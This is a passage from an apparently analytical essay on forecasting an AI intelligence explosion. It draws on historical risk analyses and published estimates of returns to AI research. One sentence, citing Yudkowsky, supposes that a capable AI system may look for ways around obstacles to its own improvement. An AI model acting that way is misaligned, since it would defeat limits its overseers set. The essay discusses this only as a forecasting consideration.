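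Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division, "didn't believe it from the first minute," he said in a 1982 interview quoted in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. He found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a report dated August 1946, a year after the first bomb test.

They compared how fast a patch of air would gain and lose energy at each temperature it might reach. The patch gains energy when nitrogen nuclei react with one another, and loses it when hot electrons give off radiation, which escapes because air is transparent. The fire can spread only if the patch gains energy faster than it loses it. Nobody had measured how often nitrogen nuclei react at such temperatures, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that any two nuclei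 that hit each other hard enough to touch would react, that every reaction released 17.7 million electron volts (about as much as the most energetic reaction they considered likely), and that all of this energy stayed where it was produced.

Inside Science quotes them as concluding that, even on those assumptions, losses "always overcompensate the gains due to the reactions." They were troubled that the ratio of losses to gains shrank as the assumed temperature rose, and was less than three at the highest temperatures. But no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air that far, and further losses would take over if one did. They ended by calling for more work, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

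In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, two physicists at the Livermore laboratory, calculated what conditions would be needed for a self-spreading nuclear explosion on Earth. The oceans would have to contain about twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as they do, and igniting them would take a bomb of twenty million megatons.

I think this calculation is a closer model for the AI question than Fermi's prediction. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could not have said how fast air would burn, but they needed only to show that the process stayed below its threshold, so they could replace each unknown number with the worst value it might have. This method works only when every plausible value falls on the same side of the threshold, and current estimates of r fall on both sides.

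### Particle colliders and cosmic rays

Particle colliders raised similar fears. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) reviews the safety arguments for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in New York and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. Critics worried about three disasters. A collision might tip empty space into a lower energy state, which would spread at the speed of light. It might produce a "strangelet," a clump of matter that converts ordinary nuclei into more of itself. Or it might create a black hole that swallows the Earth.

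The usual argument that colliders are safe is that similar collisions already happen in nature. Cosmic rays constantly hit the Moon, the stars and the Earth's atmosphere, many at much higher energies than any collider can reach, and the Moon has survived. The argument soon needed revising, because whatever a cosmic ray creates when it hits matter at rest flies off at great speed and probably passes through without interacting. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so the debris can be slow enough to stay.

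A 1999 analysis for RHIC looked at cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Any strangelets they made would slow down in the galaxy's magnetic fields and end up inside newly forming stars. A dangerous strangelet would destroy its star, so the number of stellar explosions that astronomers observe limits how often this can happen. The analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

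Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found another gap in 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because even if planets were often destroyed, every living observer would be on one that had survived. They therefore looked at when the Earth formed. If such disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. They concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year. Their corrected argument was more reassuring than the original, although the earlier review had still misjudged the strength of its evidence.

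The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano took a different approach to black holes at the LHC in 2008. They gave no probability and instead stacked three arguments, each of which matters only if the previous one fails:

1. Several different physical theories imply that tiny black holes evaporate almost immediately.
2. If they did not evaporate, those made by cosmic rays could have spared the Earth only by quickly losing their electric charge, and known physics suggests that a black hole unable to evaporate could not do that either.
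3. If they were both stable and neutral, the ones able to consume the Earth quickly would also have consumed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to trap them. Astronomers see many such stars that are very old.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), no physicist has published odds for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, but Mangano gave a figure of less than 10^−40 in a talk at Oxford. That figure is hard to take literally, because the chance of a mistake in a physics paper is far higher.

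Ord and colleagues turned this objection into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. A safety report can give only the probability of X if A is true. The probability that matters is

P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A).

In their example, a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks the argument looks solid and gives it a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the catastrophe is still very unlikely, say one in a thousand again. Then

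P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001.

The result is one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so replacing the report's figure with Mangano's 10^−40 would hardly change the result.

The chance that the argument is flawed may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff have strong reasons to be careful, yet they get 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. The 1999 strangelet analysis had about thirty steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far above the 2 in a billion that the analysis reported.

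The weak point of the formula is P(X | not A), which nobody has a good way to estimate. A flawed proof that something is safe doesn't make it dangerous, and a physicist who thinks the disaster has no plausible mechanism can set this probability as low as they like. Ord and colleagues admit that few people have any idea what value it should have, but reply that anyone who wants to use a very low one should argue for it. Both colliders have since run for years without a disaster, but this is weak evidence that they were safe, since a one-in-a-million risk would almost certainly have led to the same result.

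They recommend looking for independent arguments. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Giddings and Mangano combined several arguments for this reason. Combining arguments that share an assumption reduces the risk much less.

The formula changes confident forecasts the most, including those about AI. Suppose a model's estimate of the chance of an intelligence explosion is 1%, but there is a 20% chance that the model has the wrong structure, in which case the chance of an explosion is 50%. The overall chance is then 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 50% = 10.8%, more than ten times the model's estimate. An estimate of 99% would drop to about 89%. An estimate near one half, like the 49% from Tadepalli's simulations, hardly changes. A 20% chance of a serious flaw seems modest to me given how new these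 models are, so I doubt that a model alone could justify near-certainty in either direction.

### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The designers expected a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, though other accounts give figures between 4 and 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. One of the crew died.

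Most accounts blame an overlooked reaction. The bomb's new solid fuel contained two kinds of lithium. The designers counted on lithium-6, which neutrons turn into tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. They supposedly treated lithium-7 as inert, but fast neutrons turn it into tritium too. Ord and colleagues use the test as their main example of a model that was too narrow, and Brookings' *Castle Bravo* also blames the lithium fuel.

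Two Los Alamos scientists, Bates and Chadwick (2024), say in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* that this story is false. They agree that physicists knew little about lithium-7 in early 1954. A paper published on the day of the test estimated how readily it yields tritium, but the figure covered only one of the possible routes and was about a seventh of the modern value. By July, a new Los Alamos estimate was more than six times higher. But when Bates and Chadwick simulated the bomb with modern computer codes, the lithium-7 reactions did not add very much to the yield. They asked the rival laboratory at Livermore to check, and its codes gave similar results. They suspect some other weakness in the original calculations, perhaps in the description of materials under extreme pressure, but think the real reason may never be fully understood.

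The point about model failure still holds after the correction. Skilled physicists in a mature field, with lives at stake, correctly predicted that the bomb would explode but misjudged the size of the explosion by a factor of about two. Someone might similarly predict correctly that AI progress will accelerate but misjudge where it levels off.

Even with the result of a full-scale test, specialists had to infer the cause of the yield. Within months, new measurements seemed to confirm a plausible explanation, which survived for decades. If AI systems took over AI research and progress slowed, people would probably settle on a reason just as quickly. That reason would shape what they expected from the next attempt, and they could be wrong about it for a long time.

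### What made prediction possible

Fermi had a tested theory of the parts of the process and a measurable quantity that approached the threshold smoothly. Estimates from the small piles put the critical size too high, and the nightly readings corrected them. The theory of fission predicted what would happen just above the threshold, which the readings could not show. The physicists working on the ignition problem had no such quantity to measure, but they knew enough about nuclei and radiation to set limits. Castle Bravo's designers also had theory, but they could not set off a bomb gradually and check whether the yield was rising as they expected.

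AI research has some candidates for the measurable quantity. People still supply much of the research effort, as the uranium's own stray neutrons fed the unfinished pile, and AI adds to it. One candidate is the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues that each extra point of capability makes research about 9% more productive, against a threshold of 15%. But researchers have nothing to plot this estimate against, whereas Fermi could count layers and knew why each new one reduced leakage. Nobody can yet say how many more steps of automation lie between 9% and 15%, or whether later steps will count for more than earlier ones, as the inches of the control rod did in the handbook exercise.

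The larger gap is in theory. Estimates of r resemble the neutron graph without the physics of fission, and they would not reveal a second threshold like the one that delayed neutrons concealed. When Yudkowsky wrote in 2013, there was no theory of cognitive algorithms to match Fermi's theory of fission. He also noted a difference that makes the AI problem look more like economics than physics: uranium does not adapt to a cadmium rod, but a capable AI system may look for a way around obstacles to its own improvement. A forecast therefore has to allow for routes that the forecaster has not thought of.

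The ignition calculation supports Yudkowsky's hope that a rough answer, above or below the threshold, might be possible. But it depended on the known size of a nitrogen nucleus, which set an upper limit on how fast nitrogen could react. In 2013 nobody had a comparable limit on how much a better algorithm could help in finding the next one.

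## What do evolution and computing reveal about the returns on intelligence?

Some people hope to find a limit in intelligence itself, like the one that settled whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere. They ask how much a better mind adds to the design of the next one, and look for answers in the evolution of the human brain and in how much computer programs improve with more computing power.

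### What the proportionality thesis requires

Let f(x) be the intelligence of the best system that a designer of intelligence x can build. Under Chalmers's proportionality thesis, f(x) rises at least as fast as x, so its slope is at least 1. Suppose people at 100 build a machine at 110. With a slope of 1, that machine builds one at 120, which builds one at 130. With a slope of 0.5, the gains halve each time, so the machines never reach 120. With a slope of 1.5, the gains are 10, 15 and 22.5.

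The thesis fails if there is a ceiling just above the starting point, if the easy improvements come first and later ones are harder, or if greater intelligence adds little to design ability. It also leaves out time. Even with a slope of 1, there is no explosion if each generation takes twice as long to build as the last.

Whether the thesis is true also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Scores of 10, 20, 30 and 40 rise in equal steps, but those steps shrink on a logarithmic scale. The most useful scale here is how much research a system gets done.

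In *The Singularity* (2012), Chalmers replied to 26 commentaries on his original article. He called the thesis the key issue, admitted that he had no knockdown argument for it, and was mildly disappointed that no commentator had focused on it. He also repeated a parody of Good's argument that he had heard from a teacher in one of his audiences. A "superteacher" could teach people to be even better teachers, so there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. No such explosion has happened, presumably because a teacher who is 10% better doesn't produce pupils who teach 10% better, and because pupils' brains have limits. An AI designer, unlike a teacher, can also change the learner's brain, but the parody shows that Good's wording proves little without the thesis.

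Chalmers's own evidence was Alan Turing. Chalmers argued that Turing was only slightly better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) objects that this is a single moment at the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems. Both objections seem right. Testing the thesis takes a record of many successive improvements, and the longest available is biological.

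### The hominid record

Yudkowsky bases his case for high returns mainly on human evolution. Natural selection is a poor method of design, because it has no foresight and can only keep small accidental changes that help. A mutation that makes its bearers 3% fitter has about a 6% chance of spreading through a population, and in a population of 500,000 this takes about 875 generations. The method did not improve while hominids were evolving, so if improvements had become steeply harder to find as brains grew more sophisticated, progress should have slowed.

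Yudkowsky puts 3.2 million years between the early hominid *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and modern humans. If each step had been ten times harder than the one before, the second would have taken 32 million years.

A sceptic can reply that these are just names on fossils, and that nobody knows whether the two intervals covered equal cognitive progress. Yudkowsky admits that this is hard to quantify, but he thinks brain sizes, preserved tools, campfires and the shape of the throat suggest steady or slightly accelerating progress.

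A more serious difficulty is that selection on brains probably intensified. The more hominids did with their brains, the more their survival depended on having good ones. If the two steps were equal in size, simple division gives the increase in selection needed to hide a given rise in difficulty:

| Difficulty of the second step | Time it should have taken | Extra selection needed to fit it into 1.8 million years |
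|---|---|---|
| Same as the first | 3.2 million years | 1.8 times |
| Twice the first | 6.4 million years | 3.6 times |
| Ten times the first | 32 million years | 18 times |

A moderate increase in selection could therefore hide a doubling in difficulty. Yudkowsky mentions a claim that human genetic change sped up a hundredfold after agriculture began. But ten thousand years at that rate equal only a million years of ordinary evolution, and much of the change may have involved digesting milk and wheat.

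He also argues that very small gains could not have driven the process. A mutation that gives a 0.1% advantage has a 0.2% chance of spreading, and needs about 26,000 generations, or more than half a million years, to do so. If the benefit of each improvement had shrunk that far, hominid evolution would almost have stopped. He acknowledges a loophole in this argument, since a slight mental advantage might have brought a disproportionate reward, for instance if everyone preferred the cleverest available mate.

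Brain size provides separate evidence. The human brain is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's and uses roughly 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same thinking on 19%. If extra thinking were worth little, the brain would shrink and the body would use the saved energy elsewhere. Hominid brains grew instead, so better mental "software" must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. Fourfold growth was enough, which contradicts any theory that human intelligence needed a brain a hundred times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that this evidence gives a number for the returns.

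He then asks what happens when the designer itself improves. Natural selection put roughly steady pressure on hominid intelligence from outside, whereas a self-improving AI would improve itself, and its ability to do so would grow with its intelligence. He expects such a system either to stall at a low level, because it is too weak to make useful changes, or to get past that point and improve faster and faster.

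The growth rule from the first section gives a less dramatic answer. If constant effort produces equal steps, β is 1 on that scale. If the mind then does its own research, with output proportional to its position on the scale, each step arrives sooner than the last. But ability grows by the same percentage every year, so r is exactly 1. For that percentage to rise, a mind twice as far up the scale has to do more than twice as much research. This is plausible, since chimpanzees have brains a quarter the size of human brains and do no research, but the fossils can't confirm it because they show only how hard the steps were.

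### Planets where intelligence never evolved

Learning from our own history has another problem. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, point out that every evolved civilisation finds that evolution produced its ancestors, however unlikely that was. They imagine a universe in which only one in 10^1000 planets with life ever develops human-level intelligence. The few civilisations in it would look back on an unbroken series of evolutionary successes, just as we do.

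How much this matters depends on an unsettled dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. The self-indication assumption favours theories on which more observers exist, so it makes it likely that intelligence evolves easily, with almost no need for fossil evidence. Under the main alternatives, the details of the record matter. Shulman and Bostrom find that the record is still consistent with intelligence being extremely hard to evolve, though it excludes many particular ways in which it could have been hard. Chalmers agrees with them that luck alone does not explain the evidence from octopuses, which evolved intelligence separately.

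The timing of evolutionary steps is also evidence of how hard they were. Yudkowsky illustrates a result of Robin Hanson's with a crowd of lockpickers who each have five hours to open five locks. Every lock takes longer than five hours on average, some ten hours and some a hundred, so almost everyone fails. Among the few who succeed, the openings are spread fairly evenly over the five hours, and the hundred-hour locks take no longer than the ten-hour ones. If the path to humans contained several such hard steps, they should also be spread across the Earth's history. Complex cells and multicellular life took about a billion years each and could be hard steps. The few million years from *Australopithecus* to humans are too short, so that stretch was probably about as easy as its short duration suggests.

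The conclusion isn't certain. *Computation complexity of AGI design* describes a brain with an easy part, which ordinary selection can improve, and a hard part, which appears suddenly by extraordinary luck and replaces a cruder version. Selection then continues from the new combination. In this model, the hard step could still lie between chimpanzees and humans, where many people would intuitively put it.

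Shulman and Bostrom's rough neuron counts suggest that nearly all of evolution's search happened before hominids appeared. They estimate that all living animals have about 10^25 neurons, and that nervous systems have been evolving for a billion years. Before agriculture, humans had fewer than 10^18 neurons in total. Even if hominids had had that many for five million years, they would account for less than a billionth of all the neuron-years. This fits Yudkowsky's picture of human intelligence as icing on a chimpanzee cake.

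However, what is hard for evolution is not necessarily hard for engineers. Evolution almost never produced a freely rotating wheel, because half a wheel is useless, but people design wheels easily. Yudkowsky infers that engineers should find every stage on the way to human intelligence easier than evolution did, but he concedes that the relative difficulty of the stages could differ. For example, engineers might need eighty years to match *Homo erectus* and another ninety to match modern humans. He would be astonished by that, since nothing observed suggests such an irregularity.

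The biological record also ends at humans, so it contains no data on intelligence above the human level, the range that matters most here. Yudkowsky and Chalmers both argue that it would be a coincidence if evolution had stopped just below the limit of what is possible. Yudkowsky adds that people are visibly far from optimal, as most cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. These arguments are good evidence that greater intelligence is possible, but much weaker evidence about how hard each further improvement would be.

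### Equal gains at rising prices

The best argument that an intelligence explosion would fizzle comes from computing. If a program plans by checking every possible sequence of moves and has ten options at each point, each extra move it looks ahead takes ten times as much computing. Clever methods can skip most of the possibilities, but in many problems the computing needed still grows in roughly this way. Thorstad cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues that covered chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. In each, exponential growth in computing power brought at best linear gains in performance.

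Scaling laws, a more recent example, are formulas fitted to experiments that describe how a model's prediction error falls as developers add computing power, data or parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). Typically the error is proportional to the input raised to a small negative power. If that power is −0.05 for computing, halving the error takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much computing power, and halving it again takes about a million times more than that.

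Whether this shows diminishing returns depends on the units. Chess and Go ratings are designed so that a given lead in points always means the same odds of winning. A 400-point lead means odds of about 10 to 1, and an 800-point lead means about 100 to 1. So when a program's rating rises in a straight line, its odds against an unchanged opponent improve exponentially.

A small gain in a measured score can also mean a large gain in research ability. If a project has 100 steps and fails when any one of them goes wrong, a system that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes 13% of such projects. At 99% it finishes 37%, nearly three times as many, and at 99.9% it finishes 90%. Further improvement can add at most 10 percentage points on projects of this length, so large gains continue only if longer projects are worth doing.

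Whether the search argument leads to a fizzle therefore depends on how much an extra point on some test raises a system's productivity, compared with the extra computing it takes. If the point takes ten times the computing but makes the system ten times as productive, the two effects cancel. If it only doubles productivity, returns fall quickly. Nobody has established this relationship for research in general. Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate it for one field, AI research.

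### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad's paper is the most systematic philosophical case against an intelligence explosion. He disputes the strong claim that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds ours by orders of magnitude. He gives five reasons for doubt, starting with the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. As a warning, he cites world population, which grew so fast in the twentieth century that a model published in 1960 projected it would become infinite in 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion. The example is a good reason not to extend an accelerating curve indefinitely, but it has less force against the more modest claim that AI progress would accelerate through several doublings and then slow.

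Thorstad next argues that good ideas become harder to find because the easy ones are found first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Using AI systems would not help, he says, because the difficulty lies in the problem and not in the researcher. But the growth rule already includes this effect as β, and progress still accelerates whenever λ is larger than β. Thorstad therefore needs to show how quickly ideas become harder to find, which he partly concedes when he notes that models predicting explosive growth often include diminishing returns.

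Two more of his reasons concern limits on the whole process. One is that a single slow component can hold back the rest. If nine tenths of an algorithm's running time can shrink to nothing and the last tenth cannot shrink at all, the algorithm becomes only ten times faster. The other is that physics sets limits, and the transistors in the best chips are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. Both restrict how far acceleration could go, but neither shows that it would never begin.

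Thorstad's remaining reason is that intelligence seems to grow more slowly than the resources used to produce it. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 to 114 billion. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, and he asks what that could mean. This is a fair challenge to anyone who talks about intelligence multiplying a thousandfold. Researchers who estimate r can avoid it by measuring efficiency or research output instead, but they then have to explain how those relate to intelligence.

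A later defence of the hypothesis, *rebooting the singularity*, responds to recent philosophical critics. It separates a weak version of the hypothesis from the strong one, and argues that the weak version is much easier to support and nearly as worrying for AI safety. It also defends strong growth directly, with evidence from machine learning and a new mathematical model of when such growth occurs. The weak version may be enough for someone deciding whether to prepare, but the direct defence matters more for predicting whether progress accelerates, and it again depends on measured rates.

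### Does intelligence depend on its surroundings?

François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, objected to the idea of raising intelligence by improving a brain. He argued that intelligence comes from a mind together with its body, culture and tools, so upgrading the mind alone is like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and changing nothing else. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. He also noted that people with exceptional IQs do not take over the world.

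The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had published Yudkowsky's paper, answered these points one by one in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The reply accepts the theorem but denies that it matters, because the theorem averages over all "possible problems", most of which have no pattern. For example, after a coin has come up heads a thousand times in a row, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1001/1002 that the next flip will be heads. Averaged over every conceivable sequence of flips, the rule does no better than guessing, but it does far better in our world, where some coins are biased.

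MIRI responds to the point about exceptional people by arguing that human brains all have nearly the same design, so the differences between them are little evidence of what other designs could do. It would have been wrong to conclude that humans couldn't reach the Moon because even the smartest chimpanzee doesn't build rockets. MIRI's main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, with no human games to learn from. In three days it went well beyond the best human players, although people had accumulated knowledge of Go over many generations.

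AlphaGo Zero is weaker evidence than MIRI suggests. Go has exact rules, and a computer can play millions of games without touching the outside world, so experience was easy to get. AI research falls between Go and biology, since much of it happens on computers but large experiments take time and chips. Chollet and MIRI disagree about how much experience a mind needs, and neither measured it. Chollet is right that a mind needs some, but MIRI is right that this alone doesn't show that it needs a lot.

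Chollet also argued that civilisation has been improving its own problem-solving for centuries and has made only linear progress. MIRI replies that this is wrong because world economic output has grown exponentially. That growth counts against a general law of linear progress, but it doesn't support an explosion, because steady exponential growth is what Yudkowsky calls "combustion". MIRI broadly agrees with Chollet that recent scientific progress has been linear, but blames human bureaucracy, which it would not expect to affect a single unified AI.

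### Ruling out curves

To resolve such disputes, Yudkowsky proposes that each side check its growth curves against history. This is the first of three steps. It examines one position at a time and also requires supporters to state how regular they assume the curves to be. The table of hominid intervals above gives a small example. Anyone who believes that difficulty rose tenfold must also believe that selection on brains became about 18 times stronger, and biologists could look for evidence of that.

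The second step puts the rival positions into a common format to show which assumptions lead to which outcomes and which facts count against them. It does not yet decide between the positions. The third step is to build a single model broad enough to contain the truth, give simpler and more regular curves more initial weight, and update on the historical evidence. Sampling from the remaining curves would then give a probability for an explosion, and removing parts of the model would show how much that probability depends on them. Tadepalli's simulations do something similar with recent data on AI, but they use only one family of models.

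Yudkowsky thought this could help with only some questions. He thought it might show whether human intelligence is close to the maximum, whether Good's argument holds, and whether an explosion would happen inside one project or across the whole economy. He also hoped to learn how steep the curve is near human level and whether early growth would be smooth or jerky.

Yudkowsky did not expect to learn when an intelligence explosion would happen. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated the computing power of a human brain and forecast when machines would match it. The hardware arrived in 2008, earlier than Moravec had forecast, but human-level AI did not. Yudkowsky also doubted that strong data would become available on the last warning signs before an explosion, or on how the effect of smarter researchers compares with that of a thousandfold increase in computing power. He may have been too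 pessimistic about that comparison, because AI companies now have both researchers and computing power and can vary them.

The evidence from evolution and computing mostly counts against the scenarios with the least acceleration. A fizzle in which every step is ten times as hard as the last fits the hominid record badly, and a barrier exactly at human level would be a strange coincidence. A milder fizzle, with an r of 0.7, is compatible with everything in the fossil record. This is partly because r also depends on how much additional researchers duplicate one another's work, and the evolution of individual brains has no bearing on that.

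Yudkowsky and MIRI both cite a 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat a "World Team" that chose its moves by vote, with about five thousand people voting on a typical move. They take it as evidence that human brains combine poorly, and expect AI systems to do better because they can copy skills directly. But Kasparov was apparently reading the team's online discussions during the game. Yudkowsky added a footnote saying that this substantially weakens the evidence, though MIRI's reply four years later used the match without mentioning the problem.

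## Can past AI research show whether the feedback would accelerate?

The record of AI research might show whether r, the returns to research effort, is 0.7 or 1.5, which fossils can't show. For more than a decade, a growing number of people have worked on AI software while the software improved. If the record shows how much improvement the extra effort brought, we can calculate r from it.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

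In the growth rule, software can improve at a constant rate while the workforce expands only if the extra effort exactly offsets the extra difficulty. In that case r is the ratio of two growth rates that researchers can measure:

r = λ/β = growth rate of software quality ÷ growth rate of research effort.

Researchers usually measure software quality by fixing a level of performance and recording how much less compute it takes to reach it each year. Forethought cites an OpenAI study in which the compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Researchers measure research effort by counting people, papers or money.

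The crudest calculation covers computer algorithms in general. On problems with large datasets, the median class of algorithm became 28% more efficient per year. Forethought compares this with American programming jobs, which grew about twelvefold between 1970 and 2014, and with computer science degrees, which grew 20- to 25-fold. These work out at roughly 7% a year, so r is about 28 ÷ 7 = 4. Forethought advises particular caution here, which is justified because nearly half of the algorithm classes hardly improved. The median is close to the edge of that group, so a slightly different selection of algorithms could have brought r down towards zero.

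### Chess and other software

The best data come from computer chess. Stockfish is a free chess program whose developers work in public and estimate how many rating points each new version gains. In *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, converts those points into the extra computing time that would have improved the program by the same amount. It measures research effort by the number of tests the developers ran on proposed changes.

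The estimated r is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is roughly a one in eight chance that the true value is above 1. The tests also use computing power, so the estimate doesn't isolate the contribution of people.

For four other kinds of software, Epoch AI had only an average rate of improvement over several years, which it compared with the number of people publishing in the field. Forethought lists the resulting medians:

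- 1.1 for linear programming, a standard method for finding the best plan under constraints
- 1.4 for computer vision
- 1.6 for reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error
- 3.5 for programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once

All four estimates are above 1, but none significantly so. With one data point per field, nobody can check whether the growth rule fits, and the estimates depend partly on the researchers' prior assumptions, so Epoch AI gives more weight to chess.

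Epoch AI cites an estimate of about 0.32 for the whole American economy, and got 0.25 when it tried to repeat the calculation. Software research seems to have much higher returns than research in general. But Epoch AI doubts that its figures are strong evidence for an explosion from software alone, because hardware improved about as fast over the same years and may have made much of the software progress possible.

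### Eth and Davidson's case for a higher value

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's analysis in March 2025, rely most on AI-specific evidence such as the computer vision estimate. They argue that 1.4 is too low because it counts only reductions in the compute needed for training. Developers also improve models after training, such as by fine-tuning them or giving them tools, and one such technique often helps as much as a fivefold increase in training compute. Newer systems can also do things that older ones could not do at all, which a measure of efficiency at fixed tasks does not capture.

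Eth and Davidson think that each of these omissions might raise r by up to a factor of two, and they guess that r is currently between 1 and 4. They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 because the researchers' stock of chips would no longer grow during a software-driven intelligence explosion.

The two upward corrections are judgements, and without them, halving 1.4 gives 0.7, the value Forethought uses to illustrate a fizzle. Some upward correction is reasonable, since Chan and colleagues also note that most estimates leave out improvements made after training. But people had to find those improvements too, and if their number grew faster than the rest of the field, research effort also grew faster than the estimate assumes, which cancels part of the correction.

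### Two methods from Ho and Whitfill

Ho and Whitfill (2025) revisited the question for Epoch AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They first repeated the earlier method, using the number of published papers to measure effort, and added language models. Their central estimates for three fields of AI are between about 1.2 and 1.9. The estimate is 1.89 for language models (90% interval 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09). For reinforcement learning, the interval is 0.38 to 2.71.

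Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1. These results also do not independently confirm the earlier ones, because the method is nearly the same and Ho worked on both.

Their other method uses OpenAI data from 2022 to 2025 and counts both staff and compute as research inputs. It needs four numbers. The growth rates are continuous, so a rate of 0.69 means doubling in a year and 1.1 means tripling.

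- Training efficiency grew at 1.1 a year, or about threefold.
- Spending on compute grew at 1.3, or 3.7-fold.
- The number of staff grew at 0.85, or 2.3-fold.
- Compute gets a weight of 0.67 and staff a weight of 0.33.

The weights come from an economic rule of thumb that, in competitive markets, an input's share of spending equals its importance in production. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, which makes compute 59% of the total. A fuller calculation gives about 75%, and Ho and Whitfill took the average. Dividing output growth by input growth gives

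r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96.

So the same two researchers, in the same article, get 1.89 for language models from paper counts and 0.96 from company data.

The weights hardly affect the second result. With compute at 59% it would be 0.99, and at 75% it would be 0.93. The rate of efficiency progress matters far more, as a few alternative values show:

| Training efficiency doubles every | r by the company-data method |
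|---|---|
| 4.5 months | 1.6 |
| 7.2 months | 1.0 |
| 7.6 months (Ho and Whitfill's figure) | 0.96 |
| 8.4 months | 0.86 |
| 14.3 months | 0.5 |

These values are not extreme. Tadepalli cites a study of 231 language models that estimated the doubling time at 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3. Chan and colleagues use a more recent estimate of 4.5 months. These two credible estimates give values of r on opposite sides of 1, and Ho and Whitfill's figure misses the threshold by less than two weeks.

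All of these values also come from a period when compute was growing. They would be lower if compute were fixed, and how much lower depends on how well extra labour can replace experiments.

### Weaknesses in the data and the model

Ho and Whitfill sharply criticize their own estimates, partly because ideas move between fields. For example, language models use residual connections, which let information skip over layers of a network, and that idea owes a lot to work in computer vision. A count of language papers leaves out the people who developed it. OpenAI's staff numbers similarly leave out the academics whose work the company uses.

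This omission probably makes r look too low in the company data, since academic staff and compute have grown more slowly than the companies' have. Adding them would lower the growth rate of total inputs, so the same output growth would give a higher r. If total inputs had grown at 0.9 a year instead of 1.15, the estimate of r would be 1.2. But including all of computer vision would also add many papers that did nothing for language models, and Ho and Whitfill know of no good way to decide which papers to include.

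The number of papers is a poor measure of research effort because much of the work is training models, which a paper count doesn't capture directly.

Output is no easier to measure, because nobody has a detailed record of software quality over time. Both methods therefore use an average rate and assume that progress was steady. Ho and Whitfill think the evidence for this assumption is weak. They suggest that software progress may have sped up with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. An average over the whole period would hide such a change.

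The growth rule may also fail at high speeds. Economists developed it for whole economies, in which the number of researchers and their output both grow by a few percent a year. After full automation, the research workforce might grow by several factors of ten in a few years. The rule has no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so it implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress almost immediately, even though experiments take time to run.

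Eth and Davidson offer some evidence that the rule holds over long stretches. In many industries, including shipbuilding and aerospace, costs have fallen by a roughly constant percentage each time total production doubled. For transistors and solar panels, the pattern lasted for decades and over several factors of ten. They acknowledge that these curves track production, and that the savings may come mostly from practice rather than research. The curves make it less likely that the rule would break down after one or two doublings, but they are much weaker support for using it when the workforce multiplies a thousandfold within a year or two.

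### What an r well above 1 would imply

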